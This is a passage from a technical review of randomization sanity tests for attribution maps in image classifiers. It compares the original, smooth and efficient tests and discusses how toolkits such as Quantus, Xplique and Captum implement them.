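| | M4 | 0.539 ± 0.019 | 0.555 ± 0.015 | 0.653 ± 0.046 |
| | M5 | 0.597 ± 0.012 | 0.623 ± 0.004 | 0.618 ± 0.012 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | M2 | 0.576 ± 0.045 | 0.608 ± 0.042 | 0.577 ± 0.047 |
| | M3 | 0.691 ± 0.045 | 0.658 ± 0.054 | 0.709 ± 0.047 |
| | M4 | 0.673 ± 0.057 | 0.678 ± 0.050 | 0.646 ± 0.052 |
| | M5 | 0.639 ± 0.039 | 0.651 ± 0.050 | 0.628 ± 0.023 |
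| ImageNet, VGG-16 | M2 | 0.523 ± 0.043 | 0.533 ± 0.060 | 0.548 ± 0.032 |
| | M3 | 0.650 ± 0.050 | 0.649 ± 0.051 | 0.651 ± 0.047 |
| | M4 | 0.637 ± 0.053 | 0.688 ± 0.052 | 0.630 ± 0.041 |
| | M5 | 0.597 ± 0.043 | 0.613 ± 0.041 | 0.610 ± 0.039 |
| Mean of all 16 | | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Each variant beats the original test in 12 of the 16 settings, and the original never has the best score of the three. Hedström and colleagues conclude that their changes made the test more reliable, but note that no version scores close to 1 and that some differences are not statistically significant.

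If each comparison were a coin toss, a variant would win 12 or more of 16 about 4% of the time. But the settings share networks, images and attribution methods, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent comparisons would. The smooth test's four losses also all occur in the four settings with group M3.

### How large the differences are

About three quarters of the efficient test's total advantage over the original comes from MNIST, where it averages 0.68 and the original averages 0.57. On Fashion MNIST the averages are 0.66 and 0.63. Across the eight ImageNet settings they are 0.625 and 0.623, which is practically no difference. The smooth test averages 0.635 on ImageNet.

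The black background of MNIST images may explain part of the efficient test's lead on that dataset. A disruptive change to the input fills the background with noise, removing the zeros that kept the entropy of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps low. The trained network's map then starts with higher entropy, which has less room to rise when the network is randomized, so the efficient score drops. MetaQuantus counts this drop as a correct reaction, although it comes largely from the background. If this explanation is right, the lead should come mostly from the input disruption scores.

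In every ImageNet setting, the gap between a variant and the original is smaller than the standard deviation of either. On the two small datasets, the efficient test beats the original by more than both standard deviations in five of eight settings, four of them on MNIST. The smooth test does so only for group M5 on MNIST.

These standard deviations are rough, since each comes from three runs. In the first row of the table they range from 0.002 to 0.119. They may also be too large. In the MetaQuantus paper, the standard deviation printed beside an average over input and weight disturbances is the mean of the two standard deviations. If the two results vary independently, the average varies less than that. For example, if both standard deviations are 0.05, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.035, not 0.05. If the 2024 table uses the same calculation, some of the gaps are more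 meaningful than they look.

Hedström and colleagues write that overlapping scores are expected from such similar tests and do not call for more repetitions. That is reasonable for showing that the tests behave alike, but three runs are too few to show that one is more reliable than another on ImageNet. According to the software's readme, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *metaquantus* page, results may also vary slightly with the random seed, and two of the efficient test's 12 wins are by 0.001.

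Another of the efficient test's wins is uncertain because the table and a chart in the paper's supplement disagree. For ResNet-18 and group M3, the efficient test is ahead of the original by 0.709 to 0.691 in the table, but behind by 0.700 to 0.705 in the chart. With the chart's figures, the efficient test wins 11 settings instead of 12, the original is the best of the three in one, and the means hardly change.

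On ImageNet, the choice of attribution methods matters more than the choice of test. On VGG-16, the original test scores 0.523 with group M2 and 0.650 with group M3, a difference of 0.127. The largest gap between any two tests in the same ImageNet setting is 0.058. This seems to conflict with the MetaQuantus paper's finding, which Hedström and colleagues cite, that the set of methods has only a limited influence. Group M2 may do badly because its two methods work similarly. They probably get similar scores, so a tiny disturbance could swap their ranks.

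### Whether disruption should lower the score

MetaQuantus rewards a metric whose scores get worse when the network is broken. This makes sense for many metrics, but it is doubtful for the original randomization test. Suppose a method's maps depend entirely on the weights, and the experimenter breaks the network by changing the signs of a third of its weights. Running the randomization test on the broken network still changes the map completely, because the test replaces those weights too. The similarity is therefore near zero for both the intact and the broken network. The test is correct both times that the map depends on the weights, but MetaQuantus rates it lower because its scores don't get worse.

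Earlier results for the original test are consistent with this. In the MetaQuantus paper, disrupting the weights made the test's scores worse in 54% of cases on ImageNet, 46% on MNIST, 41% on Fashion MNIST and 34% on a dataset of digits pasted onto photographs. If the test had no tendency in either direction, its scores would get worse in about 50% of cases.

The efficient test fits the criterion better. If a trained network's map has an entropy of 3.0 and the fully randomized network's map has 4.0, the score is 0.33. A broken network's map probably has higher entropy before randomization. If it starts at 3.8 and also ends at 4.0, the score falls to 0.05, and this drop improves the test's result in MetaQuantus. Some of the efficient test's lead may therefore come from how well its formula matches the criterion. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix to the MetaQuantus paper that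 the assumption behind this criterion might not always hold, and that the claims would have to be proved separately for each metric.

### Only the end state

MetaQuantus needs a single number per image, but the original and smooth tests produce one for every stage of randomization. Hedström and colleagues therefore used only the correlation between the trained network's map and the map after full randomization. They expected this choice to help both tests.

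Layer order cannot affect the end state, so the experiment provides no evidence about it. The experiment also does not show how reliable the layer-by-layer curves are, although the 2018 verdicts were based on them. It does isolate the effect of averaging over noisy inputs, a gain of about 0.01, because averaging is the only difference between the smooth test and the original in this experiment.

The MetaQuantus paper scored the original test by averaging the correlations from all layers. The test reached 0.697 with ResNet-18 on ImageNet and the methods Saliency, Input×Gradient and GradientSHAP. This is close to the table's 0.691 for group M3, which has LRP-z+ in place of GradientSHAP. Because the groups differ, the two scores cannot show whether dropping the intermediate stages made the test more reliable.

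### Consistency without faithfulness

A metric can get a perfect MC score without using the attribution map. Suppose it returns 1 if the network still predicts the original class and 0 otherwise. By definition, a minor disturbance leaves the class unchanged, so every score stays at 1 and, if ties are always broken the same way, every rank stays the same. A disruptive disturbance changes the class, so every score falls to 0. All four numbers are 1 or practically 1, even though the metric gives the same score to a careful explanation and to random numbers.

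Hedström and colleagues state that reliability does not imply validity. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that better measurement cannot close the gap between the two, because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Anyone who turns it into a metric must choose how to read the explanation as a statement about the model, which inputs to check that statement on, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even though each metric is a sensible reading of "faithful". Their framework covers metrics that leave the model fixed, so it does not extend directly to randomization tests.

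The same kind of choice separates the original test, which gives a higher score for any change in the map, from the efficient test, which does so only for a rise in disorder. An MC score of 0.65 rather than 0.61 is not evidence that either choice is right. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reasons for such choices must come from the setting where people use the explanation. Their example is a US lender that refuses a loan and must by law tell the applicant the main reasons. The applicant needs to know which facts counted against them, and a map or list of factors could change completely and become more disordered under randomization while still identifying the wrong ones.

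## What the software toolkits compute

Researchers can run a randomization test by calling a function in a software toolkit instead of programming the test themselves. The written definitions of these tests leave many choices open, and the toolkit uses its default for any choice the researcher doesn't specify. Two studies can therefore run a test of the same name on the same network and images and still report different numbers.

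Quantus, a Python library with more than 35 metrics for evaluating explanations, includes the original, smooth and efficient tests. The code repository for Hedström and colleagues' experiments, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, points to Quantus for every metric they used. Anyone repeating their results therefore needs to know the library's version as well as the formulas.

### From a definition to a function call

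Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* includes a working call to the original test. It runs the test for Saliency and Gradient on a ResNet-18, using bottom-up order, Spearman rank correlation and normalization, and plots the similarity after each randomized layer. Adebayo and colleagues randomized from the top down, so a reader who copies this example runs a different test under the same name.

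The call supplies a function that computes attribution maps, because Quantus needs new maps each time it randomizes a layer. *API*, the metrics overview for the Xplique toolkit, also lists randomization among the metrics that need the attribution method itself, not only its finished maps. This can introduce error. If a researcher computes the original maps separately with 200 steps of Integrated Gradients and the toolkit recomputes them with 20, some of the measured change comes from the difference in steps.

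Another choice is which output to explain. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of a raw score involves only that class, while the gradient of a probability also depends on the competing classes. In a trained network, the main competing class may be a similar one, but a random network may spread its probability over all classes. When probabilities are explained, randomizing the weights therefore also changes which classes the explained class is compared with. Two of Quantus's release notes list fixes to its handling of softmax, so the effect of this setting can also depend on the version.

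### Normalization and signs

For each map, Quantus computes the attributions, optionally normalizes them, and then optionally takes their absolute values. The order matters when the normalization treats positive and negative scores differently.

If three pixels score 10, 2 and −1, dividing by the largest absolute value gives 1, 0.2 and −0.1, and the negative pixel ranks last by absolute value. Scaling each sign separately, with positive scores divided by 10 and negative ones by 1, gives 1, 0.2 and −1, and the negative pixel ties for first. Separate scaling can therefore change the rank correlation, which normally doesn't depend on scale.

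Version 0.3.0 of Quantus made division by the maximum the default normalization, replacing a rule that treated positive and negative values differently, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. Version 0.3.2 added the optional second-moment rule, which depends less on a single extreme pixel. The release notes up to version 0.6.0 list no further change to the default. The choice between these two rules doesn't affect Spearman correlation on signed maps, but it can affect SSIM.

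Several other releases changed code that affects the tests:

| Quantus release | Change | Consequence for a study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.0 | Division by the maximum became the default normalization | Default SSIM scores from older versions may differ |
| 0.3.2 | Second-moment normalization added | The user has to select it |
| 0.4.1 | Squared distance added as a measure | Larger values mean more change, the reverse of a similarity |
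| 0.5.0 | Smooth and efficient tests added | Neither is available in older versions |
| 0.5.1 | Bugs fixed in the efficient test | Scores from 0.5.0 need checking |
| 0.5.3 | Attribution settings added to the smooth test | Older smooth scores may not reflect the user's settings |
| 0.6.0 | Bug fixed in the passing of normalization settings | Older scores with custom normalization need checking |

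The fix in version 0.5.3 could matter a great deal, because in the tutorial these settings include the name of the attribution method. The release note does not describe how the bug affected scores.

### How the random weights arise

Quantus wraps the network in a module whose `get_random_layer_generator` function randomizes the weights. It has separate wrapper modules for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two frameworks it supports, so the same test may generate random weights differently in each.

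Programmers commonly either draw fresh weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did, or shuffle the trained weights within each layer. Drawing fresh weights removes everything the layer learned, while shuffling preserves the weights' average, spread and extreme values. If most of a layer's trained weights are positive, most of the shuffled ones are too, so a map that reflects only this property will look unchanged. The two procedures can also produce weights of different sizes, which affects how confident the random network is and possibly how disordered its maps are.

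Most of PyTorch's standard layers with weights have a function, reset_parameters, that draws new values from the layer type's default distribution. Code that randomizes a model by looking for this function by name leaves all other weights unchanged. In PyTorch's attention layer, which many transformers use, the reset function is named _reset_parameters, with a leading underscore, so a "fully randomized" vision transformer could still contain trained attention weights.

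Shuffling can also do less than its name suggests. NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, has a function called permutation that reorders an array only along its first dimension. In Keras, TensorFlow's interface for building networks, the first dimension of a convolutional layer's weights is the height of the filters. Applied to 3 × 3 filters, the function would only rearrange their three rows, in the same way for every filter in the layer. There are six possible orders, and one of them leaves all the filters as they were. A filter that detects vertical edges may have three identical rows:

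| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

Reordering the rows of this filter leaves it unchanged. An attribution map could therefore still show vertical edges after "randomization" because the edge detectors are intact, and the attribution method would be wrongly blamed.

After the last step, the experimenter can catch both problems by comparing every array of weights with its trained counterpart and looking for arrays that are unchanged or differ only in the order of their rows.

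### Batch normalization

The tester has to decide separately how to handle batch normalization layers. During training, each of these layers records the mean and variance of its input activations. At inference, it subtracts the recorded mean, divides by the square root of the recorded variance, and applies a learned scale and shift.

Suppose the batch normalization layer recorded a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and its learned scale and shift have no effect. The experimenter randomizes the convolutional layer before it, whose outputs now have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the batch normalization layer keeps its trained values, its own outputs have a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Practically all of them are negative, so the next ReLU units output zero and no gradient passes through them. With a recorded mean of −5, practically all the outputs would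 be positive, and the ReLU units would pass both the values and the gradients through unchanged.

Resetting the layer to its usual starting values, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, avoids this mismatch. The outputs then pass through almost unchanged, and about half the units are on. Shuffling the recorded values would give each channel another channel's statistics. These three treatments can produce very different maps from the same random convolutional weights. If enough units switch off, a gradient map is all zeros, and its correlation with any other map is undefined. The software then has to return an error, leave out the image or substitute a number.

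The shape of the curve also depends on whether batch normalization layers count as separate steps. A ResNet-18 has 20 convolutional layers, 20 batch normalization layers and one fully connected layer, so the curve has 41 steps if the batch normalization layers count separately and 21 if they are reset along with the convolutions. Counting them separately reduces the final classifier's share of an average over steps from 1/21 to 1/41.

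### Seeds

Fixing the random seed lets another researcher reproduce the same weights, but it does not show how much the result depends on those weights. If 1,000 images share one random network, the variation between images does not measure how the scores would differ with another network. To measure that, the experimenter needs to use several seeds, average over images separately for each seed, and compare the averages.

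If the code resets the random number generator to the same seed before every layer, layers of the same type and shape can receive identical weights. VGG-16 has five convolutional layers with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters. These would all have the same random filters, making the network much more regular than one with independent draws.

### Settings of the smooth and efficient tests

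The Quantus readme, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *quantus* page, describes the smooth test as comparing the averaged maps of the original network and the fully random one. Hedström and colleagues defined the test for every stage of randomization and plotted whole curves. If a study gives only the test's Quantus name, "Smooth MPRT", readers therefore can't tell whether it used the whole curve or just the end.

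It also has to state the number of noisy copies, because a score from 10 copies could be considerably noisier than one from the 50 that Hedström and colleagues recommend. It has to state the noise level relative to the range of pixel values, since a standard deviation of 0.2 would be negligible for values between 0 and 255.

For the efficient test, the readme specifies discrete entropy, the histogram entropy of the written definition. The number of bins has to accompany the score because it can change the order of methods. Using a different complexity function would change the test even more. Quantus also has a separate metric called Complexity, which computes the entropy over pixels that DEEL's documentation describes. The tutorial prints values between about 10.4 and 10.6 for Saliency maps of 224 × 224 pixels, close to the maximum of 10.82. If the efficient test used this function, a map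 that started at 10.5 could score at most

(10.82 − 10.5) / 10.5 ≈ 0.03

Even a map that became as disordered as possible would appear to have barely changed.

Higher scores are better in the efficient test but worse in the other two tests when they use a similarity measure, so anyone who ranks methods across several metrics also has to reverse one of the scales.

### One curve, several scores

Researchers often want a single number from the original test's curve of similarities. Suppose a method has similarities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 as the four layers of a network are randomized in turn. The average over the whole process is 0.40, which suggests the map kept a fair amount of its structure. The last value is 0.10, which suggests almost nothing survived the loss of all trained weights. Both are correct, but the last value describes only the end state.

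The choice can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose another method has similarities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so its map changes sooner but then stops changing.

| Summary | Method A: 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | Method B: 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one of four layers | 0.80 | 0.40 | B |
| Average of four stages | 0.40 | 0.33 | B |
| Area under the curve, starting from 1 | 0.51 | 0.41 | B |
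| Last value | 0.10 | 0.30 | A |

The area includes the trained network, whose map has a similarity of 1 with itself. I divided the area by the number of steps.

The last value shows whether any of a map remains without trained weights, and method B does worse on it. An average measures something different and also depends on the order in which the layers are randomized.

The last value has this meaning only in a cascade. According to its readme, Quantus can also randomize one layer at a time, and the last similarity then comes from a network with only one random layer. The averages can also differ between the two procedures, as they did for Meijer and Bos, so a study has to state which one it used.

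Averages can also hide negative correlations. If half the images have a correlation of 0.8 and the other half −0.8, the average is zero, as it would be for unrelated maps. But a strongly negative correlation means the new map is close to a reversed copy of the old one.

### An average in climate science

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) used Quantus to compare attribution methods for climate data. They trained two networks to recognise the decade of a global temperature map from a climate simulation covering 1920 to 2080. One was a plain multi-layer network, and the other a small convolutional network with three weight layers.

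Their randomization score is the average Spearman correlation over all L layers:

q = (1/L) Σ ρ(original map, map after randomizing layer l)

With only three layers, each correlation has a weight of one third in the average. Correlations of 0.9, 0 and 0 give the same score as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, although a method with the first set of correlations ignores one layer almost completely.

They then converted the average, q, into a skill score, 1 − q/qᵣ, where qᵣ is the score of a random baseline map. This works only if the baseline map stays the same when the weights change. A newly drawn random map would have a correlation near zero with the old one, and dividing by that correlation would make the skill score meaningless. If the baseline is fixed, qᵣ is 1 and the skill score is 1 − q. The invented curve above would then have a skill score of 0.60 using its average and 0.90 using its last value.

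On the multi-layer network, the skill scores for 50 samples ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. With a fixed baseline, these scores correspond to average correlations between 0.42 and 0.01. Gradient, SmoothGrad and related methods did better than methods that multiply by the input, and a form of LRP that counts only positive contributions did worst. The gradient group also did better on the convolutional network. Bommer and colleagues nevertheless chose a different form of LRP for their case study because it did well on other properties, and they suggested using SmoothGrad alongside it.

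Their description leaves two points unclear. The formula refers to a network with changed weights in layer l, which suggests independent randomization, but they later mention "successive randomization". They also describe adding noise to the trained weights instead of replacing them. Adding noise of 0.2 to a weight of 3 gives 3.2, which has nearly the same effect, whereas a newly drawn weight could be −0.5. If they did add noise, the scores depend on its strength and are not comparable with those from full replacement.

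### Xplique and Captum

The *Model Randomization Metric* in DEEL's Xplique toolkit describes a test that randomizes a copy of the network and returns the mean Spearman correlation over all images. By default, the test randomizes the 25% of layers nearest the output and uses a seed of 42.

This default covers only the beginning of the original test. In VGG-16, the last quarter of the layers contains the three fully connected layers and at most one of the 13 convolutional layers. Nearly all the trained feature detectors remain, so a high score is weak evidence against a method. In the invented comparison, stopping after the first quarter of the test would make method A look twice as bad as method B, although A does better once all the layers are random.

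Users can change the stopping point with the stop_layer option, which accepts a fraction, a number such as 3 or a layer name. Setting reverse=False starts randomization from the input end. Since 0.5 means half the layers and 3 apparently means a position, 1.0 and 1 could produce very different networks. The documentation also says that scores range from −1 to 1 and that lower is better. Taken literally, this means a map that exactly reverses the original gets the best possible score, even though it still highlights the same pixels.

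Captum's metrics do not include a randomization test. They include infidelity, which checks whether a map predicts how the output responds to changes in the input, and sensitivity_max, which measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. Neither metric changes the model's weights. The name sensitivity_max can be confusing because Quantus lists its randomization tests under "Randomisation (Sensitivity)". A large change in the map is a bad result for a method under sensitivity_max but a good one in the original randomization test. Captum users can still run the test through Quantus, whose built-in explanation function is a wrapper around Captum.

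### What a study has to report

Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that the original authors have not verified the library's metrics and that implementations may differ from the published versions. They list normalization and the use of signed or unsigned scores among the settings that often affect results significantly. The efficient test uses entropy as a measure of complexity, which the guidelines give as an example of a possible gap between what a metric is claimed to measure and what it does measure.

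Quantus's warnings recommend calling get_params, which lists a metric's settings. Publishing that list with the version number would record any defaults the researcher didn't explicitly choose. The list and version number would not cover everything, so the table shows what a complete report could look like for an invented study of the original test.

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software | Quantus 0.6.0 with PyTorch, version numbers for both |
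| Network and data | ResNet-18, its accuracy, 1,000 named ImageNet images |
| Attribution method | Integrated Gradients, 20 steps, black baseline, raw score of the predicted class |
| Preprocessing | Signs kept, second-moment normalization |
| Random weights | Fresh draws from each layer's default distribution, batch normalization reset, five seeds |
| Order | Bottom-up cascade, 21 steps |
| Comparison | SSIM, with its window size and assumed range of values |
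| Result | Full curve and last value, with the variation between seeds |

A smooth test also needs the number of copies, the noise level relative to the pixel range, and whether absolute values were taken before or after averaging. An efficient test needs the complexity function, the number of bins, and how the bin limits were set.

The guidelines also advise including a random explanation to check that a metric behaves sensibly. A random explanation that stays fixed fails the original test, while one that changes with each call appears to pass, so researchers should report which kind they used.

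## Which attribution methods the revised tests favour

A method passes a randomization test if its map changes when the weights become random. Researchers also use the test to rank methods by how much their maps change. In the revised tests, every method passes, and the ranking depends heavily on how the experimenter measures the change.

### Pass or fail

Hedström and colleagues found that randomization changed the maps of all ten methods to some degree, and concluded that all ten pass the yes-or-no test. These include Guided Backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018.

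A pass of this kind is easy to get, because all ten methods use the weights somewhere in their calculations, and new weights will almost always change their maps at least slightly. If any change is enough, the test catches only methods that ignore the network altogether, such as an edge detector, which returns the same map whatever the weights are and so has a similarity of exactly 1. A method whose map had an SSIM of 0.95 after full randomization would pass, even if a person could hardly tell that map from the original.

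Adebayo and colleagues judged that Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps looked the same to them throughout the test, while Hedström and colleagues judged that it passed because its similarity scores fell. The better normalization and the bottom-up order explain part of the fall, but the two groups also applied different standards, and neither set a similarity threshold for failure.

The missing threshold matters for intermediate scores. *Playing the network backward* reports the similarity that remains when every weight is random. On a vision transformer, a form of LRP that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones kept a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of all the methods, and a correlation of local edge directions of 0.469. On VGG-16, the corresponding values for LRP-ε were 0.341 and 0.457. The paper treats this remaining structure as a failure of the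 maps, but the same scores pass by the standard of Hedström and colleagues because they are well below 1.

An experimenter could set a reference level by computing maps of the same image for two networks with independent random weights. The similarity between these maps measures how much structure the image and the architecture supply without any training. If the two maps correlate at 0.95, the method mostly reproduces the image. If they correlate at 0.45, and the trained network's map correlates with each of them at about the same level, that similarity comes from the image and the architecture, and the weights determine the rest of the map.

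*Playing the network backward* also examines where the maps lose their dependence on the weights. It treats the backward pass as a set of random walks from the output to the pixels, and measures how much the walks differ between the trained and randomized networks. The distance runs from 0, for identical walks, to 1, for walks with no path in common. It rose at the first randomized layer and levelled off near its value for fully random networks, while the maps still resembled each other. The calculation had changed almost completely, but different paths led to similar pixels. This doesn't excuse the maps' similarity, as the paper acknowledges, because a user sees only the pixels. The distance also levels off so early that it could hardly be used to rank methods.

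Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, also use the test as a pass-or-fail check. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image by importance, without changing the network being explained. Training rewards rankings in which the most important pixels alone bring the explained network's output close to its original value. They report that Ra-NEM's maps pass the randomization test.

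A pass is harder to interpret for a learned method like this. In existing designs of this type, the second network takes intermediate features of the first as input. If only the first network is randomized, the second receives features unlike any it was trained on. Its map will almost certainly change, whether or not it previously explained the first network's decisions. Retraining the second network after each randomization would make the test more informative, but would take far more computation.

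### Guided Backpropagation moves up

Hedström and colleagues ranked the ten methods and a random attribution from 1 to 11, once under the original test and once under the efficient test, for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and for LeNet on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The rankings differed considerably between the two tests. Guided Backpropagation, which ranked below Gradient and SmoothGrad in the 2018 results, ranked above them in the efficient test.

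The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. For example, randomization could raise the entropy of a Guided Backpropagation map from 2.5 to 3.0 but leave its outlines in place, while changing a Gradient map beyond recognition and raising its entropy only from 3.4 to 3.6.

| | Guided Backpropagation | Gradient | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM after randomization | 0.80 | 0.05 | Gradient |
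| Efficient score | 0.20 | 0.06 | Guided Backpropagation |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a method can rank first in one test and lower in the other even if neither test is wrong. Guided Backpropagation's map became more disordered relative to its starting point, while Gradient's map changed more. A lower starting entropy also gives a method a higher maximum possible score in the efficient test, so its rank partly reflects how simple its maps were before randomization.

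Reversing the layer order barely affected the ranking in the original test, whereas replacing similarity with entropy affected it strongly. The choice of measure therefore seems to matter much more for a method's rank than the layer order does.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the methods are. Ten methods that score between 0.10 and 0.12 are still ranked first to tenth, and a new draw of random weights could change their order. Hedström and colleagues describe the margins between methods as small, so a difference of one or two places is weak evidence that one method is better.

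### When random numbers outrank a method

The random attribution contains no information about the network, so a sound test should rank it last. This makes it possible to check a ranking without knowing the correct maps. In every setting, the random attribution ranked lower in the efficient test than in the original, which Hedström and colleagues count as an advantage of the new test.

Still, the control did not always come last. In some settings, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it, though by small margins.

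With 100 bins, the entropy of a uniform random map of 224 × 224 pixels varies by only about 0.0001 between draws, so the random control's efficient score is practically zero. A method that ranks below the control therefore has a negative average score, which means that its maps became slightly simpler when the weights were randomized. The maps may still have changed completely, so this rank is not evidence that the method explains the network worse than random numbers do.

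The control's score still counts against the ranking, because a test cannot sort methods by how much their maps reveal about the network if it gives nearly the same score to a map with no information and to maps that may contain a good deal. Differences between methods that score close to the control should be ignored, and a method's distance above the control is more informative than its rank.

Other metrics are needed to determine whether the maps below the control contain information. Klotz and colleagues applied the efficient test and nine other metrics to five attribution methods and a uniform random map. They used ResNets that recognise types of land cover in satellite images, with 1,024 test images from each of three datasets. The five methods included DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline image and passes the difference backward, and occlusion,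 which slides a patch across the image and records how much the class score drops.

The table shows the efficient scores for each dataset and two other metrics averaged over all three datasets. The class comparison measures how much a method's maps for two classes differ. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the attribution of selected pixels and the drop in the prediction when those pixels are removed. Higher is better in every column.

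| Method | Efficient, BigEarthNet | Efficient, DeepGlobe | Efficient, Five Billion Pixels | Class comparison | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

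The random map should score about zero in the efficient test according to the formula, so the scores in the table appear to be on a different scale. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that complexity rose. The methods can still be compared with the control if the rescaling preserves the order of the scores.

In the efficient test, the random control map beat at least one attribution method on every dataset: LRP on BigEarthNet, Occlusion and LIME on DeepGlobe, and LIME on Five Billion Pixels. Three of these four differences are 0.02 or less and could be chance, but LIME trailed the control by 0.13 on DeepGlobe.

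The random map came last on the faithfulness estimate for all three datasets, usually by a wide margin. It also came last every time on a second metric that removes whole segments of the image. The maps that ranked below random numbers in the efficient test therefore did contain information about the trained network's predictions. The removal metrics have weaknesses, especially when one land type covers most of the image, but they correctly ranked the random map last, the one case with a known answer.

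LIME may score low because its maps contain few distinct values. Klotz and colleagues had it divide each image into 15 regions and assign each region a single value. Such a map can fill at most 15 bins, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 15, or about 2.7. If a random network did not respond to the regions at all, LIME's map would be constant and its score would fall to the minimum.

Klotz and colleagues also used MetaQuantus to test how consistent their metrics were under disturbances. The efficient test got a meta-consistency score of 0.68, against 0.56 and 0.60 for the two removal metrics, although it was the only one of the three that failed to rank random numbers last.

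The study also shows that rankings from the efficient test carry over poorly to new data, so someone choosing a method from one of them could easily have chosen differently with other images. Grad-CAM was the best method on BigEarthNet, and DeepLIFT was best on the other two datasets. Grad-CAM scored at least 0.13 above the control on every dataset, although it had ranked below the control in some of the settings Hedström and colleagues tested.

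### The occlusion comparison

Binder and colleagues began their criticism of the original randomization test with a contradictory ranking from an occlusion test. They reasoned that if a map marks the pixels that matter to the prediction, damaging those pixels should lower the prediction quickly. Unlike a randomization test, which changes the network's parameters, this test changes the image.

They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they made a blurred copy and found the 30 regions with the highest average attribution. They then replaced these regions one by one with the matching patches from the blurred copy and recorded the predicted probability after each step. A faster drop is better. They repeated the test with patches 8 and 15 pixels wide. On a 224 × 224 image, 30 patches cover at most about 4% of the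 pixels at the smaller size and 13% at the larger one.

Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly outperformed Gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, all of which had beaten Guided Backpropagation in the top-down randomization test.

Noise can explain part of this reversal. It improves a method's score in the randomization test, but in the occlusion test it causes some unimportant regions to be occluded, so the prediction falls more slowly.

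Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is also an imperfect criterion. A partly blurred photograph is unlike the network's training images, and damaging the regions in another way would give different measurements. They chose blurring because it removes texture but keeps the colours, which makes the altered image less unusual than random patches would. In their view, the occlusion test at least examines the trained network that people use, whereas top-down randomization produces an implausible network and has no clear connection to any practical use.

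The choice of blurring may favour Guided Backpropagation, however. Blurring removes sharp outlines but barely changes a patch of clear sky. A map of edges, such as Guided Backpropagation produces, therefore marks the regions that blurring changes most, whatever the network has learned. The comparison did not include a plain edge detector. If one did as well as Guided Backpropagation, the occlusion result would be weak evidence for the method. Repeating the test with a different kind of damage, such as replacing the patches with a uniform colour, would also help check for this bias.

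*Playing the network backward* gives a more recent example of the same disagreement, without the blurring. It measured faithfulness on a vision transformer by pixel flipping, which alters pixels in order of attribution and calculates the area under the curve of the class score. A lower area is better. Over the first 20% of pixel flips, Gradient scored 8.08 and SmoothGrad 7.02. The form of LRP that had kept the most structure after full randomization scored 6.97, clearly better than Gradient and about the same as SmoothGrad. A version of LRP designed for transformers scored best, at 6.43.

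This comparison strengthens the case for LRP more than for Guided Backpropagation. It also supports Binder and colleagues' conclusion that the original test should not be used to rank the methods that pass it, because once a method's maps respond to the weights, a larger response does not make them better explanations.

### The case against Guided Backpropagation

Other experiments and theory support the 2018 finding that Guided Backpropagation fails the top-down test, so its higher rank in the efficient test does not refute that finding. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated the top-down test on ImageNet, using rank correlation with and without absolute values, and again found the method insensitive to randomization. The paper also notes that coarse maps tend to stay more similar because of their structure, but this cannot explain Guided Backpropagation's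 result because its maps are very fine.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued on theoretical grounds that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that this reconstruction has little to do with the network's decision. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) extended the criticism to many methods with modified backward rules, including forms of LRP, and argued that these methods' maps hardly depend on the later layers.

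The reason is easiest to see for LRP-z+, which passes only positive contributions backward. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit always passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The explanation for class A starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for class B starts with all of it on the second.

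| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |

The two explanations began as opposites but are almost the same after three layers, because each layer mixes the relevance and shrinks the difference to 30% of what it was. Negative contributions could prevent this. If each unit passed 120% of its relevance to the unit directly below and −20% to the other, the difference would grow by 40% per layer.

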